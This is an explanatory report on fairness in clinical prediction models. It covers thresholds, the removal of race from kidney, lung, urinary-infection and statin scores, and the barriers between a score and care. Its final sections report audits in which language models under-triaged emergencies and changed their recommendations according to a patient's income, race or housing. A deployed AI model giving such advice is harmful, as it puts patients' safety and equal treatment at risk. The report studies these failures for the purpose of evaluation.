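These positions are partly compatible. An estimate from 20 patients is weak evidence, and a sensible planner would combine it with the results for everyone else instead of fully trusting it or ignoring it. Wang and colleagues would also limit the number of groups and start with those that are large or for whom earlier studies suggest that treatment works differently. They make an exception for minorities, who may deserve a separate check even when they are too few to affect the overall result.

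### Who decides what a false alarm costs?

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, call the exchange rate between benefits and harms a clinical judgement. In practice, researchers often take it from existing guidelines. The UK Biobank study based its 15% threshold on how British doctors use a diabetes risk score, and its 1.5% threshold on screening programmes in Britain and the United States.

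This assumes that whoever set those thresholds was weighing benefit against harm. If they were trying to stay within a budget, the threshold will make a false alarm seem worse for the patient than it is. A threshold of 15% implies that about six needless places on a diet and exercise programme do as much harm as one useful place does good. Someone who thought it took 19 needless places to do that much harm would use a threshold of 5%. At that threshold, offering the programme to every Asian participant in UK Biobank would be better than offering it to none of them, but offering it to every White participant would still be worse than offering it to none.

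Patients may also disagree with their doctors, and with each other. One might accept several biopsies to find a cancer early, while another would rather not know. Net benefit is calculated as if everyone with the condition gains equally from treatment and everyone without it loses equally. Kerr and colleagues therefore consider it a tool for policies, not for individual choices.

Accurate utilities can also favour people a service already suits, as with the weekday-morning class in Ana's town. In the example from Wang and colleagues, a case found in group 2 counts three-quarters as much as a case found in group 1, because treated patients in group 2 end up with a quality of life of 79 instead of 94. Many people would accept this lower weight if the cause is biological, but not if group 2 gets worse care after diagnosis.

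### Raising the worst-off group or closing the gap

After planners agree on the utilities, they still have to decide how much inequality matters. Wang and colleagues' two groups can also illustrate this if we add two more policies.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 67.00 | 67.00 | 67.00 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 95.00 | 88.00 | 91.50 | 7.00 |
| Use the model for everyone | 93.96 | 89.02 | 91.49 | 4.94 |
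| Treat all of group 1, use the model for group 2 | 95.00 | 89.02 | 92.01 | 5.98 |

Treating nobody makes the groups perfectly equal but is by far the worst policy for both. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone. Levelling up closes the gap by helping the worse-off group.

Many real changes narrow the gap partly by helping one group and partly by harming the other. If a hospital that treats everyone starts using the model instead, the gap shrinks by 2.06 points, about half because group 2 gains and half because group 1 loses. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group would approve, and someone who cares about the total would narrowly object. But if the hospital can use a different rule for each group, neither has a reason to choose the model for everyone, because the policy in the bottom row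 is just as good for group 2 and better for group 1. Only a planner who valued a smaller gap for its own sake would reject that policy.

The UK Biobank study includes an example of levelling down. Giving places on the diabetes programme to a random 5% of people would have narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants, but only by harming both groups. About 490 of every 500 White people given a place would not have needed it, compared with 469 of every 500 Asian people, so the White group would have lost more. The study reports that the gap would have narrowed by 25 per 10,000, but that figure seems to leave out λ. Including λ gives about 14 per 10,000. With either figure, reporting only the size of the gap would make this harm look like an improvement.

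Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say that, in practice, attempts to make algorithms fair often worsen performance where it was good instead of improving it where it was poor. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) describes a related result for statins. Researchers used data on more than 25,000 patients to compare two ways of adjusting a heart risk calculator for Black and White women and men. Recalibrating it for each group left some differences in error rates. Forcing the error rates to be similar would have led doctors to give statins to more people who didn't need them and to fewer who did.

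Moving scans from better-off areas to the most deprived fifth benefits somebody, so the objection to levelling down doesn't apply. The remaining question is how much loss elsewhere that gain justifies. Health economists have tried to measure such effects on a common scale. *A Method for Comparing Health Inequality Impact Magnitudes* (Cookson, Kaur and Skarda, 2026), for instance, illustrates its scale with hypothetical treatments for 1,336 diseases. Such a scale can help planners see whether an effect on inequality is large or small, but they still have to decide whether a scan in a deprived area is worth two elsewhere.

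## What happened when race was taken out of clinical scores?

Most estimates of a model's benefit to each group come from applying the model to existing data, so they depend on assumptions about what doctors and patients would do. Since 2020, American medical organizations have removed race from several scores in everyday use, so researchers can see what happens when predictions change. The results vary widely. One revision changed the advice for a quarter of the children in a test but barely changed their estimated benefit. Another did little for patients until a second policy followed it.

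### Urinary infections in young children

About 7% of children under two who come to an emergency department with a fever have a urinary tract infection. Children this young can't give a urine sample on request, so getting one quickly means putting a catheter into the bladder, which is uncomfortable. An online calculator called UTICalc helps doctors decide which children need this. Its first model estimates the child's risk from facts such as age, sex and temperature, and recommends a catheter if the risk is 2% or above. Its second model adds the results of the urine test, and recommends antibiotics if the risk is 5% or above.

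The 2018 version also used whether the child was Black, and estimated a lower risk for Black children than for other children with the same symptoms. In 2022 the developers replaced race with whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours and whether the child had had a urinary infection before. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 292 children.

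| | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity between Black and other children, first stage | 44 points | 14 points |
| Share of children recommended for a catheter | 59% | 56% |
| Average expected utility, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Gap in expected utility | 0.0151 | 0.0068 |

The revision made sensitivity much more equal across groups, which is the fairness criterion called equal opportunity. But expected utility, which rates the likely results of the decisions, hardly changed, and the change in the gap between groups was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

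The revised calculator changed the catheter recommendation for 77 of the 292 children. Of the 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and seven lost one. Of the 180 other children, eight gained one and 35 lost one. Overall, the revised calculator recommended a catheter for 20 more Black children and 27 fewer other children.

### How far to trust the utility figures

The gap in expected utility more than halved, and a test on 292 children could easily miss a real change. The researchers also estimated the uncertainty from random samples of only 100 children, which makes it look larger than it would be for all 292. Their figures are hard to reconcile, because a change in the gap of 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027 would normally be a clear difference, but they report a p-value of 0.44.

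By the study's formula, the gap favoured Black children. This may partly be because the formula uses each model's own predictions rather than what happened to the children. If a child's true risk is 3% but the model predicts 1.5% and recommends no catheter, the formula counts only half of the expected harm from an untreated infection. So if the older version underestimated Black children's risk, it also made their expected outcomes look better than they were.

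The utilities come from medical bills. A missed infection costs $904, for a second visit and antibiotics. A catheter adds about $424, mostly because the hospital charges more for the visit. The bills leave out the child's discomfort and the kidney scarring that a missed infection may cause. Based on the bills alone, a catheter would be worthwhile only if the risk of infection were at least around 50%. The researchers therefore had to transform the costs, and chose a constant that made the two options equally good at 2%, the calculator's threshold. Changing the advice for a child whose risk is close to 2% therefore barely changes the utility. This choice partly explains why many recommendations changed but utility did not.

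Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had an infection. At the 2% threshold, the race-unaware calculator would have recommended urine tests for 1,719 children and missed four infections. The doctors, who were free to ignore the calculator, tested 1,157 and missed two. Kinlin and colleagues don't break these results down by race, so they can't confirm that the gap in sensitivity is smaller in practice. Since 2023, UTICalc has recommended testing only when the risk is above 5%, and has suggested that doctors and parents decide together when it is between 2% and 5%. Some of the 77 children whose advice changed would probably fall into that range.

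### Kidney function

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product, out of the blood. Laboratories use the amount left in the blood to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a low eGFR means poor kidney function. The older equations gave Black patients eGFR values about 16% to 18% higher than those of other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, according to ConsultantLive, a medical news site.

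People disagree about whether this adjustment was ever justified. Coots and colleagues say in their review that developers added race to make the estimates accurate for both groups, and that it largely worked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) describes the evidence for it as studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine.

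In 2021, two American kidney organizations recommended an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. If the older equations were right on average for both groups, estimates without race must be slightly too low for Black patients and slightly too high for others. Measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, largely solves this problem. Coots and colleagues say that estimates without race are approximately calibrated when cystatin C is included.

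Before the new equation was available, many hospitals gave every patient the value for White patients. This slightly increased diagnoses of chronic kidney disease among Black adults. Supporters see earlier diagnosis as a gain because it can lead to earlier specialist care. Coots and colleagues warn that some of the new diagnoses may have been wrong and may have harmed patients.

Doctors also use eGFR to choose drugs and doses. Suppose they stop a drug when eGFR is below 30. A Black patient with a value of 33 under an equation that added 16% would have a value of 28 without the adjustment, and would lose the drug. This protects her from a drug her kidneys can't clear if 28 is closer to her true kidney function, but needlessly deprives her of a useful treatment if 33 is closer.

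### Giving back waiting time

The effect on transplants is easier to measure. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20, even if they are not on dialysis. With a 16% upward adjustment, a Black patient reached 20 only when her unadjusted value was 17.2. If her kidney function was falling by two points a year, she started to build up waiting time about 17 months later than a non-Black patient with the same test results.

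In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national transplant system, banned race-based equations for listing patients. At first, the ban had little visible effect. OPTN counted 6,605 additions of Black candidates to the waiting list in the six months before the ban and 6,629 in the six months after, and found no large change in transplants. Many hospitals had already stopped using race, and the ban did not help people already on the list.

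*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a second policy, which began in January 2023 and applied to Black kidney transplant candidates whose listing the old equations had delayed. Transplant programmes had to search for these candidates' old test results. If a past eGFR was above 20 but would have been 20 or below under a race-neutral equation, the programme had to request extra waiting time for the candidate.

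By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time, with a median of 1.7 years. In a study of 181,314 candidates reported by HealthDay (2026), the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Other candidates had no significant rise at that point, so a general change in transplants is unlikely to explain the increase. The rate for Black candidates then fell slowly, but at the same pace as for everyone else, so the decline does not suggest that the benefit wore off. Of the candidates who received extra time, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, though some of them would have had one anyway.

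The policy probably left candidates of other races with fewer transplants than they would otherwise have had, because it changed people's places in the queue but did not produce any more kidneys. If the supply had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for the others. The total number of transplants was growing, which could have hidden such a loss. A doctor who was not involved in the study told readers of the journal that published it that the findings suggest no harm to people of other races, which may be too generous. Many people would still think the policy fair, because it restored waiting time that some patients had lost under the old equation.

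Fewer than one in three Black candidates received extra time, partly because old test results were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes 274 Black patients at one hospital whom the researchers considered eligible. Of these, 109 received extra time, 104 did not have the laboratory results they needed, and the other 61 had already had a transplant, left the list or died. The Philadelphia Inquirer also describes people who learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail. They have no earlier test results to correct, so the policy does not help some of the patients who had the worst access to care.

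### Fewer people eligible for statins

From 2013, American doctors estimated the risk of a first heart attack or stroke with the pooled cohort equations, which used race as an input. A common threshold for recommending a statin was a ten-year risk of 7.5%. The American Heart Association has since released a replacement, PREVENT, which leaves out race but accounts for how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. It also predicts heart failure.

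Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch would make about 17 million American adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. Whether losing eligibility would harm these adults depends on which score predicts their risk more accurately.

If a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, treating 1,000 people with a 7.5% risk prevents about 19. Setting the treatment threshold at 7.5% implies that this benefit just makes up for the side effects, cost and inconvenience. Suppose the predicted risk for 1,000 people falls from 10% to 6%, so they are no longer treated. If their true risk is 6%, stopping treatment is the right decision by that standard, even though it leads to 15 more heart attacks and strokes. If their true risk is still 10%, stopping treatment leads to 25 more, and the harm outweighs what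 they gain by avoiding the drug.

Much of the change is probably a correction. Studies have found that the older equations overestimated risk in every racial group, which researchers attribute to changes in risk factors such as smoking and to better prevention and care. But correcting the predictions doesn't determine what the threshold should be. If guideline writers wanted to treat people who scored 7.5% on the old equations, and their true risk was 5%, the threshold should drop to 5% when the new equations are adopted.

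For Black adults, the change to PREVENT both corrects an overestimate of risk and leaves out race. We can't tell from the number of people who lose eligibility how much each contributes. PREVENT's developers report that it is suitably calibrated for Black adults, which is more informative than the change in eligibility. Evidence that this holds near the treatment threshold would be more reassuring still, because a small error there can change the decision.

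### Lung function

To test someone's lungs, doctors measure how much air the person can blow out and compare it with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for the expected amount also used race and gave lower values for Black people, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient than in a White one. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in 2023.

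Unlike a risk score, these equations define what is normal. Suppose a Black man can blow out 3 litres. If the race-based equation expects 3.6 litres, he is at 83% of normal. If the race-neutral one expects 4 litres, he is at 75%. If a fire service requires at least 80% and a disability scheme pays people below 80%, switching to the race-neutral equation means he loses the job and qualifies for the payment, although his lungs haven't changed.

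*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of the switch using data on 369,077 people from health studies and the transplant system. The table uses summaries of the results from epocrates, a medical reference service, and from Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race-Neutral Lung Function Equations Would Affect Disease Classification* (2024).

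| Decision | Estimated effect of race-neutral equations |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis of nonobstructive breathing impairment | Up 141% among Black people, down 69% among White people |
| Grading of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more Black patients classed as moderate to severe |
| Lung transplants | Black and Asian patients move up the list |
| Disability payments to veterans | Up more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans, down $0.5 billion for White veterans |
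| Jobs that require a certain level of lung function | Eligibility changes for 2.28 million people |

A worse lung function result helps people seeking transplants or disability payments but hurts people seeking jobs. In Paulus and Kent's terms, these are all polar decisions, but they don't all favour the same result, so no single equation can favour a group in all of them. The figures are projections, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned them.

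Removing race from lung function equations doesn't seem to have made them much less accurate. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, poor lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race, and race-adjusted equations don't predict clinical events any better than race-neutral ones. That is a strong argument for using the new equations in diagnosis, but a weaker one for using them to decide who can fight fires. Mass General Brigham reports that the physicians who persuaded the American Medical Association to change its guide to rating disability also warn against relying too heavily on cut-offs. A fire service could instead test whether applicants can do the work.

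### Better calibration, mostly the same advice

Race can make predictions much more accurate without making much difference to decisions. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey of about 18,000 adults to build two models of diabetes risk. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race and ethnicity.

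The race-unaware model was badly calibrated. Among Asian adults with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White adults with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. Adding family history, income, health insurance and several other variables did not fix the calibration, but adding race and ethnicity largely did.

To measure the benefit, the researchers counted the cost of screening one person as 1 and the value of finding a case as 70, so that

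expected gain from screening = 70 × risk − 1.

The expected gain from screening is zero at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%, close to the 1.5% threshold in current guidelines. If screening costs $100 in money, time and trouble, a person at 2% risk can expect to gain $40 and a person at 10% risk $600. A model that underestimates risk mostly changes the advice for people near the threshold, who don't lose much by missing a test.

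| Group | Same advice from both models | Average gain per person from using race |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

In their later review, Coots and colleagues report that 94% of people got the same advice with or without race in the model, and that using race raised total utility by only 0.2%. That gain is measured against the whole benefit of screening, and the race-unaware model already achieves nearly all of that benefit because the threshold is so low. The UK Biobank diabetes study used a threshold ten times as high, and leaving out ethnicity removed more than half of the model's benefit to Asian participants.

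Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of using race, though small on average, looks considerably larger when added up across the population. About a million Asian American adults have a predicted diabetes risk of 1% under the race-unaware model, which would not recommend screening any of them. Some 20,000 of them have diabetes.

The pattern extends beyond diabetes. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) studied three more decisions and measured each model's net benefit per 10,000 people.

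| Decision | Same advice from both models | Net benefit without race | Extra from using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.5 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.8 |

These comparisons assume that the race-aware models are right. The researchers also produced the race-blind predictions by averaging each patient's race-aware predictions across the racial groups, rather than by training new models without race. A model trained without race but with other inputs might do better, in which case race would add even less.

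The result changes when care is scarce, because even people near the cut-off then have a substantial benefit to lose. If only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, using race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues give a similar example in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, using a model based on more than a million Americans with prediabetes. If a lifestyle programme had places only for the quarter at highest risk, Black patients would get 31% of the places under a race-unaware model and 51% under a race-aware one.

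### The debate over race as an input

People who want race removed have other objections besides inaccurate predictions. Race is a social category, and clinics record it inconsistently. A model that adds the same amount for everyone in a racial category ignores differences within that category, and may encourage doctors to treat race as a biological fact. Many people also believe that institutions should not treat individuals differently because of their race, regardless of the statistics. Some physicians add that while the cause of a racial difference remains uncertain, doctors should choose the practice more likely to reduce inequality. For kidney function, that would mean accepting some overdiagnosis to avoid late referrals for transplants.

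Those who would keep race where it improves accuracy argue that leaving it out can give unequal scores to patients at equal risk. This happens if Black patients have a higher risk than White patients with the same recorded characteristics. The bowel cancer study, in which race partly made up for poor records of family history, is one of the stronger examples. But race can also help a model to reproduce past decisions, as it may have done in the study of hospital admissions, so better accuracy alone doesn't justify using it.

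The social harms of including race are hard to measure. Ladin and colleagues list damage to patients' trust among them, but say they know of no direct evidence that using race in a model causes it. Even a slight improvement in predictions could justify including race if the harm is small, but a 0.2% gain in utility probably could not if the harm is large.

GUIDE is an attempt to set conditions that both sides could accept. A panel of 14 experts voted on it over five rounds, and at least 75% of them supported each of its 31 statements. The panel did not recommend removing race from every model. When the patient's main interest is in an accurate estimate, it says that using race may be justified if three things are true of its effect on the predictions:

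- The effect is statistically robust.
- It is large enough to matter clinically.
- Other facts that doctors can readily collect do not account for it.

Developers should also explain why they included race, report performance for each racial group and look for label error. Clinicians should tell patients when a model uses race.

UTICalc would probably fail the third condition, because its sensitivity stayed at about 96% after two facts about the child's illness replaced race. The lung equations seem to fail the first condition. Diabetes screening is harder to judge, because race has a clear effect that other facts don't explain, but that effect makes little difference to most people's care. The panel cites this work and accepts that doctors may often prefer a race-unaware model even when it is less accurate. The panel's support is not entirely independent, because David Kent and Sharad Goel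 worked on both the diabetes study and the guidance.

The panel also criticizes some teams that removed race for not showing how well their new models were calibrated in each group. One revised calculator estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The original gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances, and critics feared that this would discourage these women from attempting a vaginal birth. Coots and colleagues note that the new version is about as accurate overall, but that its developers did not report its accuracy by race. An estimate that is too low could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and one that is too high could lead to an avoidable complication.

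Ladin and colleagues agree with Paulus and Kent that an accurate model isn't enough when care is scarce. They would use race only where leaving it out would harm people of colour, and they want those affected to have a say in the rules and a way to appeal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some American states used race-aware models for similar reasons to decide who should get scarce drugs. The kidney policy also depends on race, although the equation no longer does. Only candidates whom the transplant system lists as Black or African American can get their waiting time back.

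## What changes between the score and the patient's outcome?

Correcting the kidney equation did little for patients until the transplant system also restored their lost waiting time. Other corrections can also have little effect, because a score affects a patient's health only if someone acts on it. A doctor has to follow the recommendation, and the patient has to be able to get the treatment and finish it. Groups can differ at each of these steps even if the score and the threshold are faultless.

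Suppose the diabetes clinic's model works equally well on both sides of town and flags 250 of the 1,000 patients on each side. Half of the flagged patients on each side will develop diabetes if nobody helps them.

| Step | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 250 | 250 |
| Doctor makes a referral | 200 (80%) | 180 (72%) |
| Patient starts the programme | 180 (90%) | 126 (70%) |
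| Patient finishes it | 144 (80%) | 84 (67%) |

Each percentage is a share of the row above. The share of patients who finish is the product of the shares at every step, so moderate gaps at each step produce a large gap at the end. The southern rates are 0.90, 0.78 and 0.83 of the northern ones, so the share who finish in the south is 0.58 of the share in the north. If the programme prevents 40% of cases among people who finish it, it prevents about 29 cases in the north and 17 in the south.

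A better model would not help here. If southern doctors referred as many patients as northern ones, 93 southern patients would finish the programme instead of 84. Closing only the gap in completion would raise the number to 101, and closing only the gap in starting would raise it to 108. The clinic could also flag more people in the south, but it would need 429 flags for 144 people to finish, and the extra 179 people flagged would be at lower risk than those already flagged.

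### Patients whom a service can't reach

Real services lose patients at similar points. In *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease*, Wang, Hogg and colleagues (2023) interviewed all 12 staff involved in launching a model at Duke Health in North Carolina. The model is used to find people with narrowed leg arteries, many of whom never get the drugs that could prevent a heart attack or an amputation. One aim was to make care more equal.

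The model identified more than 1,000 patients a week, but a team of specialists could discuss only about 20 of them in its weekly one-hour meeting. The team gave priority to patients who were about to see their primary care doctor, because the doctor was more likely to act on a message that arrived just before an appointment. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it passes over people who rarely see a doctor. The team could also help only the patients whose insurance plans were part of the health system's care-management programme, about two-thirds of those the model identified.

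About 20% of the population had no usable data because their doctors used other record systems. One manager said these patients were more often older, poorer, sicker and non-White. The team had no automatic way to learn whether a doctor had followed its advice, so it planned to check patients' charts by hand every six months. The interviews took place in the first four weeks and included no patients, so they show where a gap could arise but not how large it became.

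### Do clinicians respond equally?

Clinicians ignore many alerts, regardless of who the patient is. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an early warning score that produced 175,357 alerts in a year at two hospitals. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Staff using another model, which predicts readmission, could offer help to only about a quarter of the patients it flagged at discharge.

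The largest recent study of whether clinicians' response to alerts depends on the patient's race comes from primary care in New York. In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,849,606 alerts about 258,254 patients. The 96 kinds of alert covered topics such as vaccination, screening and medication, and not all of them came from prediction models. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of the alerts, for example by placing an order or recording a diagnosis.

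Clinicians' responses to alerts did not differ significantly by the patient's race or ethnicity after adjustment for the alert and the clinician. Without that adjustment, responses differed slightly, and clinicians acted about 2% less often, in relative terms, for Black patients than for White patients.

Whether to adjust for the doctor when comparing groups depends on the question. Suppose one doctor acts on 20% of alerts and another on 10%, and neither treats any group differently. If 80% of northern patients but only 40% of southern patients see the first doctor, clinicians will act on 18% of alerts in the north and 14% in the south. Adjusting for the doctor removes this gap, which correctly shows that neither doctor favours the north, but clinicians still act on a smaller share of southern patients' alerts.

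The kinds of alert also differed by race. With preventive-care alerts as the baseline, Black patients' relative risk of a medication alert was 0.45 times that of White patients. The ratio was 1.31 for alerts about managing a chronic disease and 2.48 for alerts about social circumstances. The analysis adjusted for other illnesses and visit type, but some of the differences may still reflect what patients needed. If clinicians act less on some kinds of alert, a group that gets more of those alerts will see less action even when every clinician is impartial.

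Viswanadham and colleagues used a mediation analysis to try to measure how much of the difference was due to the type of alert. The results are too unstable to use. One estimated odds ratio was about 18 followed by 27 zeros, and the researchers urge caution about it. In their abstract, they suggest that clinicians may respond differently because of patients' identity, which is a stronger claim than the adjusted result supports.

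### When the advice itself is biased

A clinician can correct a biased recommendation or act on it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. The participants read about mental health crises and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from an unbiased model, and some had advice from a model that favoured the police more often when the person in crisis was African American or Muslim.

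Without advice, participants' choices showed no bias. When the biased model told them what to do, both clinicians and non-experts sent police more often to African American and Muslim men. But when the same model only flagged a risk of violence and left the choice to them, their decisions stayed unbiased. The wording of the advice determined whether the model's bias affected decisions about the patient, at least in an online experiment where participants had little else to think about.

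Explaining a model's advice seems to do little to protect clinicians from its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute breathing failure in written cases. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and that improvement could have been due to chance. Asking a doctor to review every recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard if the doctor can't easily tell when the model is wrong.

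### Why trials rarely report results by group

A randomised trial could measure the combined effect of these steps by comparing the health of patients whose clinicians have the model with that of patients whose clinicians don't. Few trials of deployed models report this effect by group. Amusa and colleagues found that analyses of equity were rare in every kind of deployment study. Only a handful of studies looked at race, sex or socioeconomic status, and these found differences in false positive rates and calibration that worsened over time.

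One trial in their review randomised the use of an early warning system across hospital wards and found 35.6% fewer deaths. Like a model's overall sensitivity, that average could hide a much worse result for a smaller group.

Part of the reason so few trials report results by group is that differences between groups take many more patients to detect. If a trial estimates its overall effect with a variance of V, the estimate for each half of its patients has a variance of about 2V, and the difference between the halves has a variance of 4V. A trial just large enough to detect the overall effect would therefore need four times as many patients to detect a difference of the same size between two equal groups. If one group makes up 10% of the patients, the trial would need about 11 times as many. Researchers could still publish each group's results with confidence intervals, so that others could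 combine results from several trials.

### Language models that recommend care directly

Some software recommends an action without calculating a separate risk score. For example, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read a description of someone's symptoms and advise them to go to an emergency department or wait for an appointment. This advice still involves a trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits, but perhaps no one has specified how the model should weigh them.

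Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found a way to estimate this hidden threshold. They asked a model how likely a patient was to need emergency care, and separately asked it what the patient should do. As in the diabetes clinic example, the threshold depends on how the two errors are weighted. If a model treats a missed emergency as r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it should recommend emergency care when the probability is at least 1/(1 + r). When r is 5, that is about 17%. Comparing the model's probabilities with its recommendations shows which r best fits its behaviour.

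The default values varied widely between models and changed with how much reasoning a model did before answering. In an earlier test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. Yet GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, was good at ranking cases by urgency. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues could not reproduce the service exactly, and the service caught fewer emergencies than a hidden threshold alone would explain.

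A hidden threshold could also differ between groups. Suppose a model correctly gives two patients from different groups a 20% chance of needing emergency care, but behaves as if r were 5 for the first and 3 for the second. It will send the first to hospital but not the second, whose threshold is 25%. Its predictions are equally good for both patients, and an auditor has no written threshold to inspect.

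### Changing only the patient's description

Most researchers look for such differences by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the best-known test, by the physician Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. Some also recommended mental health assessments because of patients' backgrounds rather than their medical needs.

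In a smaller, earlier version of the work, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o recommended a mental health assessment 73% more often for homeless patients than for the same patients with no background given. Differences in urgency were much smaller, at about 3% in the two models that showed any. Marginalised groups often got more care, which is not always a benefit, because a needless psychiatric assessment can delay treatment and stigmatise the patient. However, homelessness may sometimes be a good reason to ask about mental health.

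Later tests measured how often the advice changes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic phrase changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers, but the researchers describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. They added one phrase at a time, about race, insurance or department crowding, and told the models to ignore such facts. The rating changed in 16.0% of cases for one small general model, and in 5.3% after further training on triage cases. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

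But models change their answers even when nothing about the patient has changed. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts repeatedly and found that a model's action differed in 8.7% of pairs, with a range of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. Aljohani and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off random variation, but they compared records with an added phrase to records without one, so some of the changes may come from adding any text at all.

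A rate of changed answers can also hide real bias. Suppose a model offers an opioid to White patients 50% of the time and to otherwise identical Black patients 40% of the time. Two answers about the same White patient will differ 50% of the time. An answer about a White patient and one about a Black patient will also differ 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), so the comparison suggests no bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision,

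expected rate of changed answers = average rate with identical prompts + (difference in probability)².

A ten-point difference adds only one point to the rate. Researchers need to check which way the answers change, and not just how often.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, mostly small or older ones. They varied the race and sex of patients in 56 cases, either stating them outright or implying them with a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, the models' pain ratings differed between groups by no more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

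The results for opioids are less certain. On the same 50 cases, the study could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often some models offered an opioid. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more. Across models, the share of answers recommending the higher dose for a White man ranged from 6% to 93%. If hospitals in richer and poorer areas bought different models, their patients could get very different care even if each model treated every group alike.

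Tests of newer models have found small effects or none. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a slightly better prognosis than men, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5's accuracy did not differ significantly by race when it worked from text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together showed four significant differences. The study made 108 such comparisons, so about five significant differences would be expected by chance.

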